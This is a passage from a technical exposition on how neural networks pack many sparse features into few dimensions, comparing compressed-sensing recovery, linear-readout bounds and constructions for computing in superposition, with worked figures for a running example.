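Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, tested whether the directions have to be Gaussian. They ran 2,948,000 optimisations with eight other kinds of matrix, including random zeros and ones, random signs and rows of a Fourier transform. The transition appeared in almost the same place for all of them. The remaining differences shrank as the problems grew, and the width of the transition shrank as 1/√m. Knowing that features can't be negative raises the limit at moderate ratios. For typical sets at d = m/2, it rises from 0.38d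 to 0.56d. But all of these matrices had columns that were close to independent or perpendicular, and a matrix whose entries are all 1 would fail. They didn't test directions that a network has learned, where related features are close together.

### What noise changes

If there is a residual r, then y = Ax + r, and fitting y exactly would require spurious features to account for the noise. The usual remedy is the LASSO, which minimises ‖y − Az‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ| over all vectors z, where λ sets the trade-off between a close fit and a sparse answer. The answer is approximate, and its error grows with the noise.

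Weaker features need more dimensions. A result by Wainwright, cited by Do Ba and colleagues, covers random matrices and features that all have the same strength. If the noise in each dimension is as strong as the combined signal of the active features, order k log(m/k) dimensions are both necessary and sufficient. For features weak enough for noise to dominate, the minimum grows with the inverse square of their strength, so halving the strength quadruples it. Greater accuracy also requires more measurements. According to Price and Woodruff (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*, a fixed set of measurements needs about (1/ε) k log(m/k) of them to come within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible k-sparse fit, with error measured by length.

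Noise therefore shrinks the margin in the running example by an amount that depends on the residual. In a language model, the residual includes every weakly active feature, and nobody knows its size relative to the rest.

### A collision that no decoder can repair

Some arrangements of directions lose information that no computation can restore. For example, the three colour directions from the first section are 120 degrees apart in a plane and sum to zero, so the activation vector is zero both when all three features are active with value 1 and when none is active.

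Shi and colleagues use this case to show how much recovery depends on which inputs are permitted. With one active feature of any positive strength t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU removes the negative readings, so recovery is perfect. Colours with at most two components stayed distinct because two inputs that land on the same point can differ only by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and adding a positive multiple to a nonnegative input makes all three features active. If values may be negative, collisions begin at two active features. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) land on the same point.

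These directions are as far apart as three vectors in a plane can be, so good spacing between pairs does not prevent the collision. Whether it occurs depends on how larger groups of directions combine, which restricted isometry measures. The collision matters less when the features in the group are rarely active together. If three features are independent and each is active on one input in 5,000, all three are active together about once in 10¹¹ inputs.

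### From a lower bound to a ceiling on superposition

Elhage and colleagues turned the lower bound on d into an upper limit on the number of features. With k fixed, order k log(m/k) dimensions would leave room for a number of features that grows exponentially with d. In their toy models, however, each feature is zero with the same probability S, so an input has about k = (1 − S)m active features, and m/k is 1/(1 − S). The bound then becomes

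d of order at least −m(1 − S) log(1 − S)

At a fixed S, m can grow only in proportion to d. Elhage and colleagues also interpret the formula in terms of information, where −log(1 − S) is the surprisal of finding a given feature active and (1 − S)m is the expected number of active features.

If the unknown constant is 1, the ceiling is about 4 features per dimension when one feature in ten is active, 22 at one in a hundred, and 587 at one in 5,000, as in the running example. Donoho and Tanner's formula implies that basis pursuit would handle about 415,000 features of that last rarity in 1,000 dimensions, or 415 per dimension, which is fairly close to the ceiling.

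The substitution is correct, but it assumes that S stays fixed as features are added. Real features surely differ in frequency, and a wider layer may mostly add rare ones. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models store information about people who probably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. If k stayed at 20 while m grew, basis pursuit could handle about 7 × 10¹³ features in 1,000 dimensions, a ceiling too high to matter in practice.

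A theorem in their appendix applies the bound to the toy model. If the model reproduces every x with a small error and its encoding matrix has the restricted isometry property, then d must be at least of order k log(m/k). The proof constructs an algorithm that keeps the model's k largest outputs and refits their values to y, then applies the bound of Do Ba and colleagues to that algorithm.

"Every x" can only mean every sparse x, since with fewer dimensions than features some inputs always collide. But the bound of Do Ba and colleagues concerns inputs that are only approximately sparse. Assuming restricted isometry with a small δ would cover these inputs, but basis pursuit then already gives stable recovery, so the lower bound on d follows whatever the ReLU does. The trained models also violate this assumption. They often place two features in opposite directions, and such a pair cancels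 when both are active, which breaks restricted isometry at k = 2.

Elhage and colleagues list four differences between their model and compressed sensing, only some of which weaken the ceiling. The model decodes with one layer instead of an optimisation algorithm, but the ceiling applies to every decoder, including weak ones. If one layer has to detect every set correctly, the near-quadratic bound of Garg and colleagues is much stricter. The model's sparsity is a probability instead of a count, which matters little when the count stays close to its average, 20 ± 4.5 in the running example. The other two differences matter more. The model learns its directions and may ignore many features, and it represents the important features more accurately. A limit on recovering everything does not apply to a network that can get rare combinations wrong. For trained networks, the ceiling is best treated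 as a rough scaling argument.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports that its models change abruptly as sparsity varies, and raises the question of whether this is related to the phase transition in compressed sensing. The resemblance could be superficial, because in the toy models the change is that a single feature starts or stops being represented, while in compressed sensing the directions stay the same and recovery of the whole vector fails.

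### Whether a network could run the decoder

Iterative shrinkage-thresholding (ISTA), a standard algorithm for the LASSO, consists of operations that neural networks perform easily. It starts from the estimate z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← h(z + Aᵀ(y − Az)/L)

The bracketed term y − Az is the part of the activation vector that the current estimate does not explain. Multiplying this remainder by Aᵀ takes its dot product with every feature direction, and the constant L keeps the steps small enough for the algorithm to converge. The function h moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest entries to zero.

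The algorithm's first step computes the ordinary linear readings, scales them and applies a threshold. For nonnegative features, this step is the toy models' decoder, a ReLU with a negative bias. Later steps remove the crosstalk. In the example with three directions in a plane, feature 3 has the largest reading. As the estimate assigns more of the activity to feature 3, the remainder shrinks, and so do the false readings of features 1 and 2.

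Rearranging the update gives z ← h(By + Cz) with fixed matrices B and C, the form used in *LISTA-Transformer Model Based on Sparse Coding and Attention Mechanism* (2026), an engineering paper on fault diagnosis. This is a recurrent network, or a stack of identical layers. The plain algorithm can need many steps because each one makes only a small correction when L is large, and L has to be about 121 for random directions in the running example. The learned version, LISTA, treats B, C and the threshold as trainable weights. *Tradeoffs between Convergence Speed and Reconstruction Accuracy in Inverse Problems* (2016) describes training as adjusting these weights until a fixed number of steps comes close to ISTA's final answer. The paper adds that LISTA worked well before anyone could explain it mathematically.

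*On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that a decoder-based transformer, the general design of most language models, can implement a variant of LISTA. The prompt supplies the measurements as examples, each pairing a known vector with its noisy inner product with a hidden sparse vector. The transformer has to work out the hidden vector well enough to predict the inner product for the next known vector. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for this task, but not that language models decode their own activations this way.

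To do that, a model would need its own feature directions built into its weights and enough layers for the repeated corrections. It would also need to store the estimate z, which has one entry per feature. In the running example, z has 100,000 entries, while the layer has only 1,000 activations. A network could save space by estimating only the features that its next step uses, but then it couldn't correct the crosstalk from the others. A sparse autoencoder does have an entry for every feature it has learned, and Vompa adds learned iterative refinement to one to recover features that a single linear readout misses.

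## Theory and simulation for linear readouts

Basis pursuit would find all 20 active features in the running example without error, but the next layer of a network usually has to read them in one step, using a linear readout with a threshold or a ReLU. How well this works depends mainly on whether the readout has to succeed for every set of active features or only for most sets. With 100,000 features, 20 of them active, the standard bound is about 74,000 dimensions for every set and about 2,700 for most sets.

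### The least possible overlap

When each of m features in d dimensions is read along its own direction, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least m(m − d)/d. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof that the same lower bound holds for any readout vectors. Let M be the m × m matrix of products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, where aⱼ is the direction of feature j and bᵢ is the readout vector for feature i, scaled so that ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ = 1. The scaling matters because halving the length of a readout vector halves both the crosstalk and the signal.

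The proof is the earlier eigenvalue argument with singular values instead. At most d singular values of M are nonzero, and they sum to at least m, the sum of the diagonal. Their squares, which add up to the sum of all squared entries of M, therefore come to at least m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩² ≥ m(m − d)/d

There are m(m − 1) products in this sum, and the largest square cannot be smaller than the average one, so

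max |⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩| ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

If every feature is read along its own direction, this is the Welch bound on coherence (1974), which equals 0.0315 in the running example.

The lower bound on the sum of squared overlaps is more informative than the bound on the maximum. In the example, it is 99 per feature, while random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, which totals 100 per feature. If the features are independent and equally common, no other choice of directions or readout vectors can lower the average crosstalk variance by more than 1%.

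Shi and colleagues show that, for evenly spread directions and feature values with mean zero, the best linear readout still cuts the expected squared reconstruction error by a factor of m/d, or 100 here. It shrinks every reading to 1% of its size. This leaves the ratio of signal to crosstalk unchanged, so the smaller error does not help detect which features are active.

An arrangement can have a total close to the floor and still be bad. Borobia and colleagues give the example of repeating the same set of perpendicular axes. With 100 copies of 1,000 axes, each feature has an overlap of 1 with 99 others and none with the rest. The total is exactly 99, which is the floor, but no decoder can tell apart the 100 features on one axis. They also report measurements on 40 released weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a language model's own layers. Under the best linear readout,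 average crosstalk was within 0.05% of the floor for random directions and 0.6% to 20% above it for the learned directions in the released matrices.

The floor also rules out a uniform guarantee at 1,000 dimensions with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the readout were correct for every set of 20 features. For any feature, the 20 largest positive overlaps would then add up to at most 0.5, so the 20th would be at most 0.025. The 19 largest negative overlaps would add up to less than 0.5 in size, so the 19th would be below 0.0264 in size. The remaining overlaps would all have squares below 0.0007, so the sum of squared overlaps for the feature would be below 70. But the average of this sum across features is at least 99. The same calculation at other widths shows that a uniform guarantee with this threshold needs at least 1,400 dimensions.

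### Nearly perpendicular directions are enough

Garg and colleagues require a linear readout to have error below ε on every feature, for all inputs with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that d of order k² log m is enough and that d of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε.

The proof of the first bound uses random directions with entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, like the hyperdimensional codewords. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the roughly m²/2 pairs gives the same limit as for those codewords. The probability that some overlap is larger than μ in size is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). This limit is below 1 when d is larger than 4 ln m/μ², so at least one arrangement has no overlap larger than μ in size.

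Setting μ = ε/k keeps the crosstalk of any k features within ε and gives d = 4k² ln m/ε². For fixed k and ε, the number of features m can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d, even though the readout is linear and has to work for every set of k features.

### Feature directions can be crowded

Garg and colleagues distinguish a feature's direction, which they call its representation vector, from the probe vector used to read it out, and show how different the two can be. Proving the lower bound by showing that too many directions in too small a space must come close to one another works only if the two vectors are the same for each feature.

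The construction starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two further unit vectors a* and b*, nearly perpendicular to these and to each other. Each feature has the direction aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and the readout vector bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*. The crosstalk ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ for i ≠ j is small because every term in its expansion contains an inner product of two nearly perpendicular vectors. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readout vectors, but the cosine between a feature's direction and its own readout vector is only about 0.1.

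This arrangement needs more dimensions, and the number in the proof grows with (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 for λ = 3. It also needs long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout vector has to point almost along its feature's direction, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

Measuring only the overlaps between feature directions in a real network can therefore overstate interference, for instance when all the directions share a common component. A sparse autoencoder reads and writes each feature with separate weights, which correspond to bᵢ and aᵢ, and the crosstalk depends on the products between the two.

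### Why a uniform guarantee needs nearly k² dimensions

The proof of the lower bound starts from a lemma by Noga Alon. If an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries are smaller than η in absolute value, where η lies between 1/√n and 1/2, then its rank is at least of order log n/(η² log(1/η)). The matrix of products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ has rank at most d, so if d is small, some of the products must be large.

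The guarantee limits total crosstalk to ε, an average of ε/k for each of the k active features, so a single product above ε/k need not contradict it. The proof therefore needs a readout vector whose products with 2k other feature directions all exceed ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these products have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features has crosstalk above ε in absolute value.

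To find such a readout vector, Garg and colleagues apply the lemma to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. If d is below the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), every group contains a pair with a product above ε/k. They then draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between the two members of each such pair. Any r points have at least one line among them, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 = 2km lines. Each line stands for at least one large product, and there are m readout vectors, so at least one vector has at least 2k large products. In the running example, the groups have about 1,235 features, and at least one readout vector has at least 40 large products.

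Shi and colleagues point out that the Welch bound only limits guarantees based on coherence, which require the largest overlap times k to stay below ε. A proof that doesn't rely on coherence might have avoided that limit, but the lower bound shows that no proof can do much better.

The theorem applies only when ε is larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. This bound is 0.63 for k = 20 and m = 100,000, so the theorem does not cover an error of 0.5 in the running example. It also leaves its constant unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in k of order log m, where the condition on ε matters little for large m.

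### Adding a threshold, a bias or an activation function

Garg and colleagues prove a second theorem for detecting features with values 0 and 1. The lower bound on the number of dimensions has the same order as before, even though detecting a feature is easier than estimating its value to within ε. Each feature may have its own threshold, and its reading must exceed that threshold exactly when the feature is active, for every set of at most k active features.

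If the readout vectors are again scaled so that a feature on its own reads 1, its threshold must be below 1 and at least 0, since an empty input reads 0. About k products of size 1/k with the same sign are enough to make any threshold in this range fail. Positive products raise an inactive feature's reading to 1, and negative ones lower an active feature's reading to about 0. Such products exist by Alon's lemma and Turán's theorem, as before. A bias only moves the threshold, and an increasing activation function preserves the order of the readings, so neither changes the result.

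Garg and colleagues state this theorem for k < √m. Applying Alon's lemma in the proof requires the stricter condition k²(4k + 1) < m. The running example meets both conditions, since its value of k²(4k + 1) is 32,400.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for a known arrangement of unit-length directions, where each feature is read along its own direction with the best possible bias. An inactive feature's reading is highest when the active features are the k with the largest positive overlaps with it. An active feature's reading is lowest when the other k − 1 active features are those with the largest negative overlaps with it. The readout is right for every set of k active features if and only if, for each feature, the sizes of these overlaps add up to less than 1.

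If every overlap equals the Welch bound in size, this test allows k = 16 at d = 1,000 and m = 100,000. This result is only a guide, because no such arrangement exists for these values of d and m. The inverse of the common overlap would have to be an odd integer, but here it is 31.8.

Borobia and colleagues computed the limit on k for the best possible readout vectors and thresholds. For each feature, they solved a linear program to find the point at which no inner product and threshold can separate all inputs with the feature from all inputs without it. For random directions with m = 2d, the limit rose from about 3.2 at 50 dimensions to 8.9 at 400. The fitted growth was d^0.498, compared with the d^0.5 predicted by the k² law. In small networks trained on the fourth power of the error, the limit at 400 dimensions was 10.5.

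### One set at a time

The k² law comes from requiring one arrangement of directions to work for every active set. Vompa's bound of order k log m avoids this requirement by fixing the active set first and then drawing the directions uniformly from all unit vectors.

As in signed feature hashing, the overlaps of an inactive feature with the active ones have mean 0 and variance 1/d, and here they are also independent. With k active features of value 1, the crosstalk therefore has a standard deviation of

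√(k/d)

In many dimensions, each overlap is close to normally distributed, and so is their sum. If Φ̄(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, a threshold of 0.5 gives

false positives per input ≈ (m − k) · Φ̄(0.5 √(d/k))

For false negatives, k − 1 replaces k under the root, and the factor in front is k.

This is an estimate. To get a guarantee, Vompa compares the even moments of an overlap with those of a normal variable and finds that the average of e^(λ·overlap) is at most e^(λ²/(2d)) for every λ. For independent overlaps these averages multiply, so k active features give at most e^(kλ²/(2d)). Markov's inequality turns this into a bound on large crosstalk, and with the best choice of λ, the probability that the crosstalk reaches ε in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Adding this up over m features and solving for d gives

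d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of any error. With ε = 0.5, this coincides with the hyperdimensional bound of Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, so the running example again needs about 2,700 dimensions for a 1% chance of failure. Vompa adds a term for noise.

Noise uses up part of the same margin because its variance adds to that of the crosstalk. At 1,000 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each reading would raise the combined standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.17. The normal estimate of false positives per input would then rise from 20 to nearly 200.

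In a trained network, the directions are fixed and the active features change from input to input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive a limit on k of order d/log m for this case. They assume each feature is active independently with the same probability, and they choose a bias that removes the average crosstalk. If all overlaps are at the Welch bound, handling an average of 20 active features with a 99% chance of success would take about 4,100 dimensions. The result depends on the directions being evenly spread and the features being independent.

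Compressed sensing has a similar gap between guarantees for all active sets and guarantees for most of them. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes a "square root bottleneck" in guarantees based on coherence, which limits k to about √d. This limit does not apply if sparse recovery only has to work for most sets. The book adds that the active sets in many natural signals are not uniformly random, so results that hold for every set remain relevant.

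### The simulation

Vompa tested the normal estimate with 40,000 trials for every combination of d (64, 128, 256 or 512), m (512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096) and k (from 2 to 24). The active features were chosen at random and all had value 1, and there was no noise. A trial failed if any feature's reading differed from its true value by more than a limit, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The comparison left out settings with fewer than 100 failures, so it covers failure rates down to 0.25%, with a sampling error of at most about 10%.

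The predicted failure rate was the sum of the estimated error probabilities of all features. The ratio of the predicted to the observed rate approached 1 as failures became rarer. The prediction was too high at high failure rates, because a trial with several wrong readings counts as one failure, while the sum includes each reading separately. It was also too high when two features were active (k = 2), because they disturb each other through the same overlap and both readings fail together. Directions with random signs, normally distributed entries and Laplace-distributed entries gave similar results.

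The simulation supports the estimate where a linear readout works well, but it tests only random directions, not learned ones, whose overlaps may depend on which features occur together. The largest simulated m was also only 1/24 of the value in the running example. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative and notes that the theorem's assumption of uniform directions may not hold in those models.

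### The running example at 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions

With k = 20, m = 100,000 and a threshold of 0.5, the normal estimate gives the following numbers.

| | d = 1,000 | d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the crosstalk on an inactive feature | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | 3.54 | 5.00 |
| False-positive rate per feature | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
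| False positives per input | 20 | 0.03 |
| False negatives per input | 0.003 | 0.000003 |

Doubling the number of dimensions cuts false positives by a factor of about 700. The standard deviation of the crosstalk falls by only 29%, but the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply that far less of the crosstalk exceeds the threshold. By the same estimate, the average falls to one false positive per input at 1,460 dimensions and one per 100 inputs at 2,160. The proven bound of 2,700 is therefore about a quarter higher than necessary for random directions.

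The 20 false positives at 1,000 dimensions are partly due to the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is halfway between the values of inactive and active features, but there are 5,000 times as many inactive features. Raising the threshold to 0.67 reduces the total errors per input from 20 to about 0.3, made up of about 0.11 false positives and 0.17 false negatives. A more negative bias raises the threshold in a ReLU layer. The improvement depends on all active features having the value 1, since a feature active at 0.6 would usually stay below the new threshold.

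Normalisation makes a fixed threshold harder to use. Many language models rescale the activation vector to a set length before passing it to the next layer. Vompa notes that this scales signal and crosstalk equally, so their ratio doesn't change. But with 80 active features instead of 20, the vector is about twice as long before rescaling, so each active feature's reading is about half as large afterwards. A bias that suits 20 active features is therefore wrong for 80, and vice versa.

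### Why the figures for every set are so much higher

If 20 active features each overlapped with an inactive one by the Welch value of 0.0315, all with the same sign, the crosstalk would be 0.63 and the readout would be wrong. Random directions can produce much more crosstalk because their overlaps vary in size. At 1,000 dimensions, the 20 features that overlap most with a typical feature produce crosstalk of about 2.4 on it, or 17 standard deviations. A random set of 20 would practically never consist of exactly these features, but a uniform guarantee has to cover that set too.

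For random directions, the probability that a given set causes a false positive on a given feature is at most e^(−d/(8k)). Avoiding all such errors therefore takes roughly 8k ln N dimensions, where N is the number of possible errors. One set has about 100,000 inactive features, so it needs about 1,800 dimensions. Reducing the chance of any error to 1% raises this to 2,700, the figure from the fixed-set bound. If every set has to work, as in superimposed codes, N is about 4 × 10⁸⁶. ln N is then 17 times as large as for one set, so about 32,000 dimensions are needed.

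The proof with nearly perpendicular directions shows that an arrangement with no overlap above 1/40 must exist at 74,000 dimensions. A 99% chance of drawing one at random requires 88,000. Limiting every overlap to 1/40 keeps any sum of 20 below 0.5, but it is stricter than necessary because 20 large overlaps rarely fall on the same feature with the same sign.

| Directions and requirement for k = 20, m = 100,000 | Dimensions |
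|---|---|
| Random, one set, 1% chance of any error, normal estimate | about 2,200 |
| Random, one set, 1% chance of any error, proven bound | about 2,700 |
| Random, every set, direct count of sets | about 32,000 |
| Random, every set, all overlaps below 1/40 | about 74,000 |
| Designed, every set, threshold 0.9 | 2,209 |

The last row replaces the random directions with a construction known from superimposed codes, to show how much the randomness matters. Each feature gets a different polynomial f of degree at most 2, with all arithmetic modulo 47. There are 47³ = 103,823 such polynomials, enough for all the features. The dimensions form a 47 × 47 grid, and the direction for f has the entry 1/√47 at each of the 47 positions (x, f(x)) and zeros elsewhere.

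Two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most two values of x, so no two directions overlap by more than 2/47. Twenty active features therefore produce crosstalk of at most 40/47, or about 0.851, on any inactive feature. No overlap is negative, so every active feature has a readout of at least 1, and a threshold of 0.9 classifies every feature correctly for any set of 20 active features.

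The lower bound still requires d to grow at least nearly quadratically with k. It allows arrangements that need far fewer dimensions than random ones, but the margin in this example is thin. If one of the features were active at 0.8 instead of 1, its reading could fall below the threshold.

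## Theory for networks that compute with packed features

The readouts discussed so far use one threshold per feature, or 100,000 thresholds in the running example, but a layer with 1,000 neurons can apply only 1,000. The layer also has to combine old features into new ones and pack the results again into the 1,000 activations that the next layer receives. Any crosstalk that the layer doesn't remove becomes part of the next layer's input.

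### Why computing is harder than storing

For two features with values 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute whether both are active as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Suppose its input also contains crosstalk e. If neither feature is active, the ReLU's input is −1 + e, and the ReLU removes the crosstalk as long as e is below 1. If one is active, the ReLU's input is e, and positive crosstalk passes through. If both are active, the output is 1 + e, so all of the crosstalk passes through.

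Sharing neurons among features makes this much worse. A linear layer that computes nothing new, and only moves every feature from its old direction to a new, unrelated one, reads each feature and writes the reading along the new direction. This includes the 99,980 inactive features, whose readings should be zero but are typically off by 0.14. For random directions, each of the m readings has a variance of k/d and leaks into a new readout through an overlap with variance 1/d, so together they add about mk/d² to the variance of the crosstalk. In the running example this is 2, so the standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 1.4, which is larger than the signal.

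Thresholding every reading before the writing step would prevent most of this. But the layer has only one neuron per hundred features, so it must add up the errors of many readings before applying a nonlinearity.

### Counting the possible tasks

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the size of a network that computes with packed features. Their tasks include rearranging the features into any given order and computing the AND of each of m′ pairs of features. They proved that the AND task requires at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. A network with d neurons per layer can therefore compute at most order d²/log d features.

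The proof counts the possible tasks, each of which is a list of feature pairs whose ANDs the network must compute. If the architecture is fixed, the parameters alone determine what the network computes, so two lists that require different outputs need different parameters. The number of bits in the parameters must therefore be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists, as in the counting argument for Bloom filters. With 100,000 features there are about 5 × 10⁹ pairs, so naming one pair takes about 32 bits and a list of m′ ANDs takes about 32m′ bits. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, and if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, d² must be at least of order m′ log m′.

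With 1,000 neurons and 16 bits per weight, one weight matrix holds 16 million bits, enough to specify at most about 500,000 ANDs. Basis pursuit could recover 20 active features out of 7 × 10¹³ from the activations of the same 1,000 neurons. The layer can represent many more features than the number of ANDs it can compute because feature directions can be random, whereas the weights have to specify which features to combine.

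The bound also holds for networks that give wrong outputs on a fixed share ε of the inputs, as long as ε is below one half. Two tasks can then share the same parameters only if their correct outputs differ on at most 2ε of the inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore count a smaller family of tasks, in which any two differ on more inputs than that. The argument works for any activation function and needs only two active features per input.

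The bound applies to an architecture that can perform every task in the family, but a single, regular task may need far fewer neurons. The bound is also weaker if the outputs may come in any order, and the required number of bits falls to order m′ if errors are allowed as well. The step from parameters to neurons assumes a fixed number of d × d matrices. A network has more weights at the same width if it has more layers or gives every input feature its own neuron.

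### Rounding after every step

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the lower bound. Its activations resemble a counting Bloom filter in which each feature's codeword has on the order of log m ones at random positions among the d neurons. A readout averages the activations of the neurons where a feature's codeword has ones. This average is at least 1 for an active feature and at most on the order of 1/log m for an inactive one.

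To compute an AND, the network sends both inputs to the neurons in the output's own codeword, with a bias of −1. These neurons receive a total of 1, 0 or −1 when two, one or none of the inputs are active, so the ReLU outputs 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Codewords of different outputs overlap a little, which causes some stray activations. To dilute these, the network averages over each output's codeword, then writes the results into new codewords and rounds. The matrices for reading and writing have a row or column for every feature, but they are multiplied together in advance, so the finished network contains only d × d matrices.

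Rounding works because the correct activations are whole numbers. If the noise on each neuron stays below 1/4, a few steps with a bias and a ReLU restore the exact values, so no error reaches the next layer.

The limit on noise determines how many neurons the network needs. In the rearranging task, let p be the share of ones in a codeword, which is of order (log m)/d. Each neuron collects the readings of about pm features, and every active feature adds an average error of p to each reading. The noise on the neuron is therefore about p²m per active feature, or order m(log m)²/d². Keeping it below 1/4 requires on the order of √m · log m neurons, which is only a factor of √(log m) more than the lower bound.

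ANDs are harder to compute when many of them share an input, because that input partly activates many outputs' codewords at once. Adler and Shavit handle any input that appears in more than m′^(1/4) outputs separately, by assigning codewords to inputs instead of outputs. Output codewords are enough for rarely used inputs. Similar codes also appear in small trained networks.

All of this assumes at most two active features. For k active features, the width the construction needs grows by a further factor of order k · 2^k · log m. At k = 20, k · 2^k alone is about 21 million, so the construction would need far more neurons than features. The lower bound does not grow with k, so a better construction might avoid this growth. Some limit on k seems necessary, because without one, a single layer that computed m′ ANDs with many fewer than m′/log m′ neurons would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture,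 a standard assumption about how long it takes to find two perpendicular vectors in a list.

### Keeping errors small without removing them

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) instead requires every feature's linear readout to stay within a small ε of 0 or 1 on every input. Its networks never restore exact values.

Their basic layer computes the ANDs of all pairs of features at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a pair gives their AND. If each feature reaches a neuron with probability (log m)²/√d, a pair shares about (log m)⁴ neurons. A third feature reaches only a fraction (log m)²/√d of these, so if it is active together with just one of the pair, it causes a false reading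 of only about that size. When every input feature has its own input neuron, d needs to grow only as a power of log m. With packed inputs, d has to be about √m, up to logarithmic factors.

These layers represent far more than d² ANDs without contradicting the counting bound, because computing the AND of every pair is a single task and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. A later layer that uses only certain pairs has to store a list of those pairs in its own weights.

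Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already represents all of these ANDs. The readout for a pair of features adds the activations of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others. So a researcher could find a combination of features in a layer's activations even if the network never uses it.

When such layers are stacked, each layer's error carries into the next and can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after every AND layer. It takes packed Boolean features whose readouts are off by up to about 1/√d and returns the same features with errors smaller by a power of log m. Alternating the two kinds of layer lets a network emulate a logical circuit with m gates per layer, using twice as many layers as the circuit. The construction works on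 all but a negligible share of the inputs for which no layer of the circuit has more than k active gates.

The required width is m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, so for fixed k the network can handle about d^(3/2) features. In the running example, m^(2/3)k² is about 860,000, so this guarantee also requires more neurons than there are features.

### Why this construction stops at d^(3/2)

One construction thus reaches d^(3/2) features and the other nearly d². *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), the first version of *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, traces the lower figure to a single inequality. For fixed k and ignoring logarithmic factors, the AND layer leaves errors of about 1/√d, and the correction layer is proven to work only for errors up to about d^(1/4)/√m. The errors fall within that range only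 if the number of features, m, is below d^(3/2).

The correction layer tolerates less readout error as the number of features m grows, because more features share each neuron. In the closely related proof for the AND layer, each feature uses about √d of the d neurons, so about m/√d features share each neuron. If the readout errors have size ε and random signs, they add up to about ε√(m/√d) on one neuron. The ReLU can remove this noise only if it is well below 1, so ε must be well below d^(1/4)/√m.

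When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound prevents the error from falling much below 1/√d if every feature has to stay accurately readable. But a different correction layer might tolerate larger errors, so Borobia and colleagues describe d^(3/2) as a limit of this template, not of neural networks in general. Adler and Shavit's network avoids the limit because its inactive features may read as high as order 1/log m, far above 1/√d. It does keep the activation vector exact.

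At realistic layer widths, constants and logarithmic factors, not just the exponents, determine which construction holds more features. Borobia and colleagues note that d² exceeds d^(3/2) by a factor of 30 to 60 for widths of 1,000 to 4,000. However, Adler and Shavit's construction guarantees only on the order of d²/(log d)² features. With natural logarithms and constants of 1, this is about 21,000 features at d = 1,000, compared with 32,000 for d^(3/2).

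Borobia and colleagues also show that thresholding can find the active features even when no linear readout is accurate. For m = d² random directions, the limit for typical sets, order d/log m, is order d/log d, and a threshold of 0.5 almost always finds a random active set up to that size. But any linear readout that returns 1 for each feature when it is active alone has an average squared error of at least order k/d when k features are active, because of the floor on squared overlaps.

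For example, with 1,000 dimensions and a million features, 9 of them active, a typical reading is off by 0.095, but the normal estimate gives only about 0.07 false positives per input. Borobia and colleagues simulated a system with 256 dimensions and 65,536 features. Thresholding recovered the whole set of active features in at least 95% of trials for up to 2 active features, and for up to 4 when they raised the threshold to 0.6. The typical error with 2 active features was 0.088.

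Such a decoder could not serve as a correction layer, because it applies m thresholds and a layer has only d neurons. The proof also covers only a single reading. Borobia and colleagues conjecture that about d neurons can clean up noisy activations that hold nearly d² features in general directions, but this is still an open problem.

### False positives from layer to layer

An idealised network shows how reading errors build up even with a threshold for every feature. Suppose each layer reads all 100,000 features with a threshold of 0.5, sets each to 0 or 1, and writes the active ones along new random directions. With 1,000 dimensions and 20 active features at the start, the normal estimate gives:

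| Layer | Features active at the start | New false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | about 620 |
| 3 | about 660 | about 27,000 |

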